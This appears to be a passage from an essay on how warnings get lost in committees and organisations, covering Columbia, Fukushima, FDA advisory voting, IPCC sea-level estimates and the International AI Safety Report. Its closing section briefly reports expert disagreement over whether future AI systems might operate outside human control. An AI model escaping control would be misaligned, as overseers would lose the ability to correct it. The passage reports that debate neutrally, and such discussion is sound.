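1. Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch photographs, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida, on the second day of the flight. Hale knew how to request military images and telephoned a Defense Department representative on the seventh day. The representative began looking for suitable cameras, but Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had the effort stopped.
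2. Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, telephoned Lambert Austin, an engineering manager in Houston, on the sixth day. Austin asked a Defense Department office how to obtain pictures. Ham's cancellation ended this attempt too.
3. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the engineers assessing the debris, e-mailed his own engineering management on the sixth day. He learned that the shuttle managers did not want outside pictures.

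Ham had asked other managers whether anyone had a formal requirement for the images and found nobody who did, but she did not ask Rocha's team. Rocha then wrote an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, and later told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. His team assessed the damage without the images and reported that it was probably survivable, with large uncertainties. Mention of the uncertainties had mostly disappeared by the time a manager summarised the work for Ham's team. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

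None of the three requests reached a group that weighed whether to take pictures. Ham's team met regularly, but the request bypassed it through private calls and e-mails, and one person ended it. Columbia is therefore weaker evidence about consensus than Challenger. It is more useful as evidence that a warning can get lost when it has to be presented as a "requirement" and the people raising it do not know the required form.

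The board did find the same reversal of the burden of proof that Lund had described. Engineers had to show that the wing was unsafe before they could get the pictures that might have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) reports that NASA's safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better.

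Columbia's resemblance to Challenger is only partly independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory. Her book had come out in 1996, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the board brought her into its investigation. Investigators who already know about normalised deviance are more likely to look for it. But the e-mails and the cancelled call to the Defense Department are facts that don't depend on her theory.

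Columbia also offers the clearest case for acting on a doubtful warning, because the engineers were asking only for pictures of the possible damage. Suppose they had put the chance of fatal damage at 2 per cent, pictures would have revealed it, and a rescue would have worked half the time. The pictures would then have raised the crew's chance of survival by 1 percentage point. To get them, NASA would have had to make some calls, turn the shuttle and lose a little experiment time.

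### Fukushima: a calculation and an objection

In 2002 a Japanese government panel warned that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off the part of the coast where the Fukushima Daiichi plant stood. Staff at the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), commissioned a tsunami calculation based on this forecast. The 2008 result was a wave reaching up to 15.7 metres at the plant, where the ground around the main reactor buildings was 10 metres above sea level.

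On 31 July 2008, TEPCO staff discussed possible defences with Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division. He decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method behind the forecast before the company committed to any building work. One of the staff later told a court that the decision surprised him because he had expected to proceed with protective measures. People within TEPCO disagreed widely in 2008 and 2009 about how serious the tsunami risk was, so Muto was not simply overruling a shared view. But TEPCO kept the plant running during the study and built no temporary defences.

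Another warning came from outside the company. Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had asked expert panels to check whether plants met new earthquake standards. The group assigned to Daiichi met 22 times between April 2008 and June 2009, and none of its seven members was a tsunami expert, according to Hot Air's *Japanese agency dismissed member's worry about tsunami risk to nuke plant* (2011), which quotes a newspaper report.

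In June 2009 the seismologist Yukinobu Okamura asked the panel why TEPCO's report did not mention the Jogan earthquake of 869, which had sent a huge tsunami over the same coast. A TEPCO official replied that the company had used a much more recent earthquake, of magnitude 7.9. Okamura pointed out that the Jogan earthquake had knocked down a castle. The official called it a historic earthquake, and Okamura said he did not see how that conclusion followed and that the omission left him "unsatisfied". A NISA official ended the exchange by promising to follow up. At its next meeting the panel approved the report, which judged the plant's safeguards sufficient, and Okamura's objections, though recorded in the transcript, led to no changes at the plant.

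The panel had some excuse for postponing Okamura's objection, which it never formally rejected. It was reviewing an interim report on earthquakes, and TEPCO had publicly said that it would deal with tsunamis in the final report. Slides from the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2011) likewise list a tsunami review "to come later", after studies of the 869 wave. TEPCO's defenders add that the company made an honest effort in 2010 to learn more about that wave. But the tsunami arrived on 11 March 2011, before the final report, so postponing the objection protected the plant no better than rejecting it would have. The tsunami, roughly 14 to 15 metres high, flooded the site and cut off the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

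The panel also lacked an important fact, TEPCO's 15.7-metre result. The company had held this result for more than a year when its official answered Okamura, but did not give it to NISA until 7 March 2011. This resembles a hidden profile, except that the company had a reason to withhold the information. Okamura had evidence from a thousand-year-old disaster and TEPCO had a calculation based on a separate forecast, but the other experts never saw the two together.

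An event that happens once in 1,000 years is common by the standards of nuclear safety. If tsunamis like that of 869 come that often, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4 per cent chance of being hit by one. According to a TEPCO document cited in the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's slides, the yearly chance of an earthquake exceeding the new design standard was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. On these figures, the tsunami Okamura was asking about was at least ten times as likely as the shaking the panel spent its time on.

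### Which warnings fell to command

| Warning | Furthest point it reached | Who set it aside | If nobody decided otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers, 1986 | Full discussion with Marshall's managers | Four managers at Thiokol | No launch on paper, launch in practice |
| Requests for images of Columbia, 2003 | A call to the Defense Department | The head of the mission team | No pictures |
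| TEPCO's wave calculation, 2008 | The deputy head of the nuclear division | The same executive | The plant kept running |
| Okamura's objection, 2009 | The panel's transcript | A regulator's panel | The plant kept running |

Challenger shows at least three of the five stages at which a group can lose a warning. Four managers overruled the engineers, the engineers then said nothing when Reinartz invited objections, and Lucas and those above him received a report without the dissent. Columbia's engineers spoke up, but the managers with authority never discussed the request with them, and Rocha kept the strongest version to himself. TEPCO's calculation and Okamura's objection reached the last stage, where someone records a warning but nobody acts on it.

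Hierarchy was the main reason the warnings failed in the first three cases. Only Okamura's failed in a panel that was working towards an agreed report, and even there the people who answered him were a company official and a regulator. The record does not show that the other experts weighed the Jogan evidence and found it weak. They accepted a promise of a follow-up instead of an answer. The Internet Engineering Task Force allows a chair to overrule an objection only after the group has dealt with it. Under that rule, the panel could not have approved the report at its next meeting on the basis of a promise.

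Four warnings cannot show that consensus is safer than command, even though only one of them was lost in a consensus process. Organisations that run dangerous machines tend to have managers, so managers tend to be involved in their accidents whichever method is safer. At Thiokol, command and consensus worked together: managers used their authority to produce an agreement, which then hid the dissent from people who said they would have acted on it. NASA has since given dissenters a formal way to take a disagreement to higher managers.

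### Only the warnings that came true

Members of a disaster inquiry know what went wrong, so they know which memos to read. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome produces hindsight bias, the tendency to think it was easier to foresee than it was. He gave students an account of a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who had read that Britain won gave it 57 per cent. In a further experiment, people could not undo the effect when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

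The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made a related argument in her 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. American officials had many signs of Japan's intentions, which she called signals, but these were mixed with a much larger number of signs pointing elsewhere, which she called noise. Some of the noise came from earlier alarms, such as the army's full alert in Hawaii in June 1940, when no attack came. The messages that mattered were easy to pick out after the attack. Vaughan says much the same of the O-rings. The cold flight of January 1985 looked like an exception, because three nights of such cold seemed unlikely to recur in Florida, and several flights without damage had followed earlier repairs.

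Verdicts on the Fukushima accident depend heavily on the standard used to judge past decisions. The Japanese parliament's commission, NAIIC, called it "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen. A government-appointed committee found that those responsible had underestimated tsunami risks for years, according to Frontline's interview with its chairman, *Yotaro Hatamura*. The American nuclear operators' organisation INPO was more cautious and thought that a habit of questioning assumptions might have helped TEPCO, according to International House of Japan (2026).

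Japanese judges with much the same documents disagreed about how credible the 2002 forecast had been in 2008. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former TEPCO executive on charges of professional negligence. It accepted that the forecast had not been reliable enough for them to foresee a tsunami above 10 metres. In a civil case, a lower court had found the forecast credible enough to require action, and in 2022 it ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court disagreed about the forecast and overturned that judgment in June 2025.

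The acquittals do not show that TEPCO gave the warning its proper weight. A criminal court asks whether the danger was definite enough to create a legal duty, and a tail risk will often fail that test and still justify precautions. If the 13.3 trillion yen is a rough measure of the damage and the yearly chance of such a wave was 1 in 1,000, the expected loss was about 13 billion yen a year. A wall costing 50 billion yen would then have paid for itself in about four years, provided it worked. The executives' defenders doubt that the wall would have worked, because the real wave was wider than calculated and came over parts of the site that a wall built in 2008 might have left open.

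Hindsight bias affects how an inquiry judges a warning, and the inquiry also misses most of the warnings that would serve as a comparison. Suppose engineers object to 200 launches, managers overrule them every time, and 10 of the launches end in disaster. Investigators will study ten accidents and find an overruled engineer in each. They may conclude that managers should always listen, although 95 per cent of the objections were false alarms. Stopping all 200 launches might still be right if each disaster is bad enough, but investigators cannot judge that from the ten accidents alone. Accident inquiries also leave out warnings that managers heeded. Vaughan notes that NASA's managers had cancelled many launches before Challenger, and nobody can know how many of those shuttles would have failed.

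The Commission's report contains one warning that did not come true. Ice formed on the launch tower the night before the launch. Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, feared that the engines would throw the ice against the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Its engineering chief thought serious damage unlikely but could not prove it would not happen. At a 9 a.m. meeting, two Rockwell vice-presidents told Aldrich they could not assure him it was safe to fly. NASA's engineers had calculated that the ice would miss, and Aldrich went ahead.

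The Commission concluded that the ice did not cause the accident. It criticised Rockwell for an ambiguous recommendation and NASA for seeming to want proof of danger. Boisjoly and Lund said they had faced the same demand for proof over the O-rings. On this evidence, NASA launched despite warnings from two contractors about separate dangers. One of those dangers, O-ring failure, destroyed the shuttle, and few people would have heard of either warning if it had not.

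Foam had a similar history. It had come off the tank on more than four-fifths of the earlier flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and every one of those shuttles had survived. An engineer who predicted disaster after each strike would have been wrong dozens of times before Columbia. The request for pictures of Columbia was reasonable because they would have shown whether this strike was dangerous, which the track record could not show.

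The partial record of false alarms at Thiokol favours the engineers. Vaughan reports that they had never before recommended against a launch on the eve of one. Because they had raised no false alarms of this kind before the 24 earlier safe flights, their objection was much stronger evidence than one from people who object every time. Mulloy cited those flights as a reason for confidence in the boosters, but they were also a reason to take the engineers' objection seriously.

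A dispute over NASA's Orion capsule shows how little one safe flight can reveal about whether a warning was right. When Orion flew round the Moon without a crew in 2022, its heat shield lost charred material in more than 100 places. NASA traced the damage to gas trapped in the shield. In December 2024 it decided to use the same shield design on the next mission, Artemis II, which would carry astronauts. It chose a steeper return path meant to shorten the capsule's time in the conditions that had trapped the gas. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, publicly objected. Suppose a critic puts the chance of disaster on such a flight at 5 per cent, NASA puts it at 0.5 per cent, and an observer thinks each equally likely to be right. A safe return should lower the observer's confidence in the critic from 50 to 49 per cent. The loss of the capsule, the only outcome that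 would lead to an inquiry, should raise it to 91 per cent.

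## A natural experiment: drug advisory committees that changed how they vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes transcripts of its advisory committees' meetings whether the drug they discuss later proves safe or harmful, whereas accident investigators study the few meetings that preceded a disaster. In 2007 the FDA also changed how the committees vote. Researchers can therefore compare similar experts doing the same job under two procedures, and check some of their recommendations against what happened to the drugs.

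### From voting in turn to voting at once

The FDA decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the United States, and it asks a committee of outside experts for advice on the hardest cases. A typical drug committee has 11 members, plus guest specialists (Urfalino and Costa, 2010, *Public and Oral Voting in FDA s’ Advisory Committees*). In a public meeting that usually lasts a day, members question the company and FDA staff, discuss the evidence, and vote yes, no or abstain on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA makes the final decision, but it fully follows 84 per cent of committee recommendations (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024, *Innovation Adoption by Committee*).

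The 2007 change is good evidence about how experts influence one another, but only indirect evidence about rules that require consensus, because these committees can make a recommendation by majority vote.

Before the change, members took turns announcing their votes and, if they wished, explaining them. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes the transcript of a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, where the first person called on said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." At a 2001 meeting on an arthritis drug, the last voter was glad that, with the count at 5 to 2, one more vote could not change the result.

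In 2003 a committee voted on whether it could dismiss a side effect of a lung drug, Ariflo, as a safety concern. All 12 members voted yes. One of them thought everyone's answer should really be "no with the caveats", but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far", on condition that someone followed up the patients. The vote count doesn't record this doubt, which Urfalino and Costa found in the transcript.

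The FDA came under pressure to reform the committees after the maker of Vioxx withdrew the drug in 2004 over its risks. In February 2005 a joint committee voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx back on the market, and *The New York Times* then found that ten of the 32 voters had financial ties to drug companies. From the end of July 2007, members voted at the same time, at first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. They now state their votes for the record, and may explain them, only after the count.

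FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) gives the risk of "momentum" as a reason for the change and cites Banerjee's model of information cascades. It also tells chairs to draw out every member's concerns before the vote. The FDA ruled out secret ballots because it wanted the public to know each expert's opinion.

When the draft guidance came out, Medical Device Daily reported that simultaneous voting was already "not an uncommon practice". If some of the earlier meetings used simultaneous voting, a comparison of the two periods will understate its effect.

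### What changed in the meetings

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, covers 1,091 votes at 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. About 45 per cent of votes were unanimous before the committees switched to simultaneous voting, and 26 per cent were afterwards. Part of this fall came from differences in the products, members and questions. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimate that the switch reduced the chance of a unanimous vote from 44.5 to 32.1 per cent.

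Large majorities seem to have replaced most of the lost unanimous votes. Urfalino and Costa compared six committees shortly before and after the change. Unanimous votes fell from 17 of 38 to 30 of 83, while other votes with a majority of at least 75 per cent rose from 9 of 38 to 29 of 83. Together, these two kinds made up 69 per cent of all votes before the change and 71 per cent after it. The samples are so small that chance could explain the fall in unanimity, but the pattern is what one would expect if the old method had mostly hidden one or two dissenters and had seldom hidden a deep split. Committees can still agree completely, as one did in June 2026 when it supported Moderna's flu vaccine (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*).

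The discussions before the votes changed too. The *Management Science* researchers measured the range of subjects with software that represents each word as a point in a 100-dimensional space, placing words with similar meanings close together. The points are more spread out when a meeting covers more subjects. After the voting change, the spread in each dimension grew by an average of about 3.3 per cent. Members also shared the speaking time more evenly, and the proportion of questions that mentioned a committee member by name rose from 8.0 to 9.9 per cent.

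The researchers explain this by incentives. Members have more reason to ask colleagues what they think during the discussion if they won't hear the others' votes before casting their own. The researchers estimate that wider discussion accounts for 52.5 per cent of the fall in unanimity.

This estimate holds only if the wider discussion caused the split votes. A drug with puzzling trial results could produce both wider discussion and split votes, and the researchers could adjust only for the signs of difficulty they could measure, such as special FDA designations. The width of a word cloud is also a poor measure of warnings. The cloud will widen if a committee spends an hour on the packaging, but may narrow if it spends that hour on a single report of liver failure.

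### How much of it was herding?

Newham and Midjord tried to measure herding directly, using 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. In their model, each member has a private assessment of the drug, which is wrong about 20 per cent of the time. Some members vote on that assessment alone, while others also consider the votes they have heard. Newham and Midjord used the simultaneous votes to see how often members agree when nobody can follow anyone else. They then used the order of yes and no votes in the earlier, sequential voting to estimate how many members were following others.

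They estimate that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only about 9 per cent of votes were herd votes, because the earlier votes usually agreed with the member's own view or were too evenly divided to outweigh it. With about 13 votes on each question, that is roughly one herd vote per question, which is enough to hide a lone dissenter. Temporary members were more likely to be willing to follow than regular members (55 per cent against 38 per cent). This difference could matter a good deal for warnings, because a specialist invited for one meeting may be the only person who knows about a particular danger.

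Herding can also remove a mistaken objection. Newham and Midjord found that members followed one another to right answers as well as wrong ones. Simultaneous voting did better than sequential voting in their simulations because, in rare cases, sequential committees followed early voters to the wrong answer.

Less herding and wider discussion can each seem to explain most of the same fall in unanimity. In Newham and Midjord's simulations of both voting methods, herding alone raised the share of unanimous votes by 14 to 17 percentage points, compared with an actual difference of 19 points in their data. But their model leaves out discussion and assumes that members are equally well informed under either method. If narrower discussions before 2007 left members with more similar views, the estimated effect of herding may include some of the effect of that similarity.

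The *Management Science* study has the opposite weakness. Once the researchers accounted for the breadth of the discussion, the remaining effect of the voting method was not statistically significant. They fairly conclude that herding is an incomplete explanation, but the estimate is so imprecise that the remaining effect could also be as large as the whole fall in unanimity. The study also measures only whether a vote was unanimous and does not cover the order of the votes, where herding would be visible.

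Both mechanisms may operate together. Saab, in *Sequential Voting, Deliberation, and Conformity*, finds that FDA experts conformed to the votes they heard, but less so after high-quality deliberation, as we would expect if people follow others mainly when they are unsure. Newham and Midjord's simulations also fit this explanation, because voting in turn did particularly badly when members had poor information, as experts judging a rare disaster usually do.

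*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* is harder to reconcile with simple herding. It examines meetings of the panel on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005 and finds that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority. If they had been following earlier votes, they should usually have ended up in the majority. However, the study leaves out unanimous votes, which are what complete herding would produce. The pattern also appeared when the panel voted simultaneously, so hearing earlier votes cannot be the only cause. Perhaps the first speakers shaped the discussion and most members came to share their view, leaving later speakers with different concerns in the minority. If so, simultaneous voting does not remove the advantage of speaking first.

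Urfalino and Costa suggest a third mechanism. Members who voted aloud could attach conditions to a "yes". Of the 17 votes for Vioxx in 2005, one was for a lower dose, one was for children only, and two were "with restrictions". Without those four, the committee would have opposed Vioxx by 15 to 13. A member with the same reservations now has to choose between yes, no and abstaining. In the six committees, abstentions rose from 0.5 to 4.1 per cent of votes, and in the *Management Science* study a single abstention makes a vote non-unanimous. This mechanism probably explains only a small part of the fall in unanimity, because Newham and Midjord found a similar fall when they analysed yes and no votes.

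### Did the recommendations get better?

More dissent is useful only if it improves the advice. The *Management Science* researchers followed the 215 new drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA then approved. They checked which ones left the market because of safety or efficacy problems and which ones received a new boxed warning, the most serious safety warning the FDA requires on a label.

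| | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Committee recommended approval | 78 of 116 (67%) | 155 of 215 (72%) |
| FDA approved the recommended drug | 70 of 78 (90%) | 145 of 155 (94%) |
| Drug later left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Boxed warning came later, among drugs approved without one | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Existing boxed warning became more severe | 6 of 27 (22%) | 14 of 77 (18%) |

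Neither approval rate changed significantly, so the committees did not get these results by rejecting more drugs. A drug that never reaches the market has no safety record, so the data cannot show whether the committees rejected the right drugs or how many of the extra dissenting votes were false alarms.

Older drugs have also had longer to reveal their harms; a drug from 1999 had 17 more years than one from 2016. The researchers allowed for this with a statistical model that compares drugs after equal time on the market. The fall in later boxed warnings remained large and statistically significant in that model. The fall in withdrawals was not significant, which is unsurprising with only 11 withdrawals. The estimate for warnings that became more severe suggested an increase, but it was too imprecise to draw much of a conclusion from.

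Boxed warnings added after approval may also have become less common because the FDA was giving more drugs the warning at approval. It did so for 27 of 70 drugs in the earlier period and 77 of 145 in the later one. The share of drugs that ever had a boxed warning hardly changed, at 59 per cent in the earlier period and 57 per cent in the later one. Among those drugs, the share that had the warning from the start rose from 66 to 93 per cent.

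Earlier warnings protect patients, and they could mean that the committees had become better at hearing doubts. They could also mean that the FDA had become quicker to add boxed warnings after the Vioxx scandal. The FDA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules at about the same time. Every committee changed its voting method together, so no group kept the old method for comparison. The researchers' main results held when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change, and when they compared meetings with the same chair. These checks make a slow trend or a change of personnel a less likely explanation, but they cannot rule out the effect of another reform in the same year.

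The harms in this study are also much more common than a tail risk. About one in twenty of the approved drugs left the market, which is frequent enough to measure. If each approval had instead carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe, the chance of seeing even one catastrophe across 215 approvals would be only about 19 per cent. No before-and-after comparison of this size could show whether a new voting method had made such catastrophes less likely.

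### From a vote to an agreed text

Members of a panel that has to agree on a report can usually see a draft and their colleagues' comments before committing themselves. Like members of the old FDA committees, they can wait to find out what others think. If the *Management Science* paper's explanation of incentives is right, they will ask fewer questions, and a danger that only one of them knows about is less likely to come up.

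A report that everyone signs also doesn't show how many members had doubts. The FDA followed 97.4 per cent of unanimous recommendations and 81.8 per cent of those backed by only a majority. Split votes tend to concern harder cases, so the dissent may not have caused the difference, but the FDA could at least tell from it that the case was hard.

Committee members are also experts from outside the FDA. On a permanent panel, members meet the same colleagues for years and may depend on them, so dissent is probably riskier. Measures that reduce conformity could therefore matter more there, though the FDA data cannot show whether they would work as well.

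A committee can protect a dissenter's chance to speak without giving that person a veto over the result. Canen and Iaryczower studied meetings from 2007 to 2020 and estimate that most committees stopped questioning the presenters only when all or nearly all members were ready to vote, so one doubter could keep the questions going and still lose. Their model suggests that cutting this time short would generally make recommendations less accurate, although letting a simple majority end the questioning had mixed effects. Dissenters seem to have used the time to speak. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) found that members who spoke more were more likely to vote against the majority or abstain. People who disagree may simply have more to say, but these members did voice their objections.

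One advantage of a written report over a vote is that it can include conditions, like those members attached to their votes on Vioxx, and an estimate of how likely the danger is. A member who is certain that a drug is safe and one who sees a 2 per cent chance of disaster may cast the same vote if the only choices are yes and no. In 1992 an Institute of Medicine committee discussed letting FDA advisers vote on a scale, for example from one to nine, but rejected the idea as "too novel and formalistic".

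## Scientific assessments and forecasting tournaments

A panel that writes a report can quantify the risk of an unlikely disaster, which drug advisers voting yes or no cannot do. But its members then have to agree on the number, or on what to print if they can't. The climate scientists who advise governments had this problem when estimating sea level rise. The international panels that now assess AI have handled it differently, and forecasting tournaments don't require participants to agree.

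### How the climate panel agrees on a text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body whose members are governments, does no research of its own. Every few years it recruits hundreds of scientists to write chapters on what the published research shows. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts, and the chapter teams have to respond. Government delegates then meet the lead authors for several days and approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line. The rules require delegates to do their best to reach consensus. If they fail, delegates explain their differing views, and the panel records those views on request.

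A warning therefore has to get past both the scientists who write the chapter and the delegates who approve the summary. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts their chapter. But when delegates can't agree on how to word a sentence, the easiest solution is often to weaken or drop it. Few ministers read the chapters, so most decision-makers will miss a warning that appears only there.

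### The ice missing from the 2007 range

In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, broke down the projection for the scenario with the most warming.

| Contribution over the century | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sea water expanding as it warms | 28 cm |
| Melting glaciers | 12 cm |
| Ice sheets: surface melting less new snow | −3 cm |
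| Ice sheets: faster flow of ice into the sea | 0 to 7 cm |

The first three lines are best estimates, while the last is a rate multiplied by a hundred years. Faster-flowing ice added between 0 and 0.7 mm a year to sea level from 1993 to 2003, and the IPCC assumed this rate would continue. The total is about 40 cm. It would have been 87 cm if the IPCC had assumed an average of 5 mm a year.

They had reason to worry about that line. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica disintegrated within weeks, and the glaciers behind it began to flow faster into the sea. Computer models of the time could not reproduce either event. The West Antarctic ice sheet alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres.

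In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement draws attention to the expected outcome, and that policymakers then fix on the published number and neglect more extreme possibilities (Grist reprints much of the article as *Climate change the limits of consensus*). The IPCC's upper limit for sea-level rise this century fell from 88 cm in the 2001 report to 59 cm in 2007, while evidence of fast-moving ice was accumulating. The 2001 summary had also estimated how much West Antarctica might add after 2100, but the 2007 summary did not mention West Antarctica, presumably, they thought, because the scientists could not agree on a figure.

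Oppenheimer and colleagues saw a precedent in research on the ozone layer. From 1974 onwards, scientists based their projections of its decline on reactions between gases. Some worried about reactions on the surfaces of particles, but most researchers discounted these and almost no model included them. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 showed that the models had left out something important, which turned out to be these surface reactions.

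The IPCC did disclose the omission. It stated in the heading of its sea-level table that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". In the text below, it added that the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 cm if the flow grew in step with temperature, and that larger values were possible. A letter to *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of "several misleading statements", including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk.

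The defenders are right that the table's wording was accurate, and careful readers knew that its range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. But an engineer designing a sea wall needs a height, and the only complete range in the assessment stopped at 59 cm. Most of the risk of a higher rise appeared only as a caveat, without a number.

It is harder to say whether seeking consensus caused this. For *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) interviewed some of the scientists involved and described four options those scientists had.

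1. Use the existing ice-sheet models and attach a warning about their faults.
2. Estimate the ice flow by several simpler methods and print all the results.
3. Print the range but call it a probable lower bound.
4. Leave out future changes in the flow and assume it stays as it is.

They chose the fourth. They rejected the second, partly because the simpler estimates were new and had not been peer reviewed. A scientist writing alone under the same rule about sources might have left those estimates out too. Several of the authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgement possible with the information they had.

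The worried scientists may not have been a small minority either. According to Brysse and colleagues, the new observations had led many specialists on West Antarctica to reconsider, though others took the changes for short-term noise. The case is therefore weak evidence that a majority silenced a few dissenters. It is better evidence that disagreement can leave a default in place. When the authors could not agree on how fast the ice would flow, they printed a number based on no change in its speed, much as a project goes ahead when a panel cannot agree on a warning. The third course would have needed no new science, and the engineer would have learned from it that 59 cm was not a ceiling.

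### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues think the sea-level range is part of a wider pattern they call "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. If scientists were equally afraid of overestimating and underestimating, their projections would be too high about as often as too low. Brysse and colleagues argue that the IPCC's have mostly been right or too low. In 2001 it projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year.

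Scientists also face harsher criticism for overstating a danger than for understating it. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. Their measurements were sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and an agency spokesman said it would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for being too calm. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses about the future climate were often more pessimistic than those in IPCC reports. The climate scientist James Hansen had made a similar complaint about sea level, conceding that caution has its merits but fearing that too much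 of it could "lock in future disasters" (Hansen 2007).

Political attacks cannot be the whole explanation, because Brysse and colleagues find the same habit in a debate in which nobody outside science had a stake. In the 1980s, many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, and one of them wrote that it was more satisfying to look for familiar causes.

The evidence for a general bias is thin. Brysse and colleagues rely on a handful of comparisons, several of which use the same data. Sea level rose less than the middle forecast in the IPCC's first report, and temperatures have broadly matched the forecasts in its later reports. The IPCC was slightly more forceful about the future frequency of the strongest hurricanes than a later group of ten specialists. Oppenheimer co-wrote both the Brysse paper and the 2007 article, so the two are not independent. A forecast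 that is too low for the average year does not prove that the forecaster neglected the worst case.

If the habit comes from scientific training, scientists who work alone would also have it, and averaging their separate estimates would not remove it. Brysse and colleagues suspect that working in groups makes the habit worse. Soon after the 2007 report, individual scientists published estimates of up to 2 metres by 2100. But they had newer research, so comparing their estimates with the report's does not isolate the effect of working in a group.

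### The 2021 report prints the tail

By 2021 the IPCC had changed how it presented the danger of sea-level rise. For a scenario with very high emissions, it gave a likely range of 63 to 101 cm by 2100, where "likely" means a chance of at least two in three. The summary itself also said that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or 5 metres by 2150, could not be ruled out, because the ice sheets are too poorly understood. The accompanying graph shows this "low-likelihood, high-impact" case as a dashed line well above the shaded range.

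Delegates approved this text line by line, as they had in 2007, so a consensus process can keep a tail risk in its summary. Presenting low-likelihood outcomes separately helped the IPCC do this. Scientists who feared the 2-metre case could see it in print, and those who doubted it could still sign because the text kept it outside the likely range. The 2021 range also suggests that the earlier worry was reasonable. It begins at about the height where the 2007 range ended, although the two reports used different scenarios and slightly different dates.

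The new wording still doesn't give planners a probability. Suppose it costs 100 million to raise a flood barrier by a metre, and that a rise of 2 metres would otherwise cause 10 billion in damage. Raising the barrier is worthwhile if the chance of such a rise is above 1 per cent. "Cannot be ruled out" is compatible with both 5 per cent and 0.05 per cent, so a planner can't use it to decide whether to build.

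### How AI panels handle disagreement

In 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the most capable AI systems. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had to seek consensus among an advisory panel of government-nominated experts. If the panel could not agree, the chair decided, and members who still disagreed could have their objections printed in a footnote or an appendix. The writers also had to describe where and why experts in the wider field disagreed.

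This arrangement was closer to command than to consensus, because one person could not block a sentence. But a dissenter had the right to a printed objection, which the chair could not remove.

Only one of the 32 panel members used the right to record a dissent in the interim edition of Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, thought the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In a second note, Seoighe asked for more on how AI affects education, democracy and human rights. Seoighe did not ask for a stronger warning about extreme risks in either note, and the first suggests that Seoighe was less alarmed than the report.

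One objector is very little evidence, though, and the rules gave the right only to the advisory panel. The report's writers did not have it, and neither did its senior advisers, who included both Stuart Russell, who has long worried about losing control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such predictions. The chair's views also matter, because the chair had power over the wording. Bengio has warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI, but a chair who dismissed those risks would have had the same power.

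The report did not settle on a probability for the worst outcomes. The interim edition stated that experts had no consensus on how likely these outcomes were. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described disagreement about whether AI systems might come to operate outside anyone's control. Some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and some gave it a modest likelihood but thought its severity justified attention. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) later quoted this range of views, along with the experts' broad agreement that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape control, so the dispute was about future systems.

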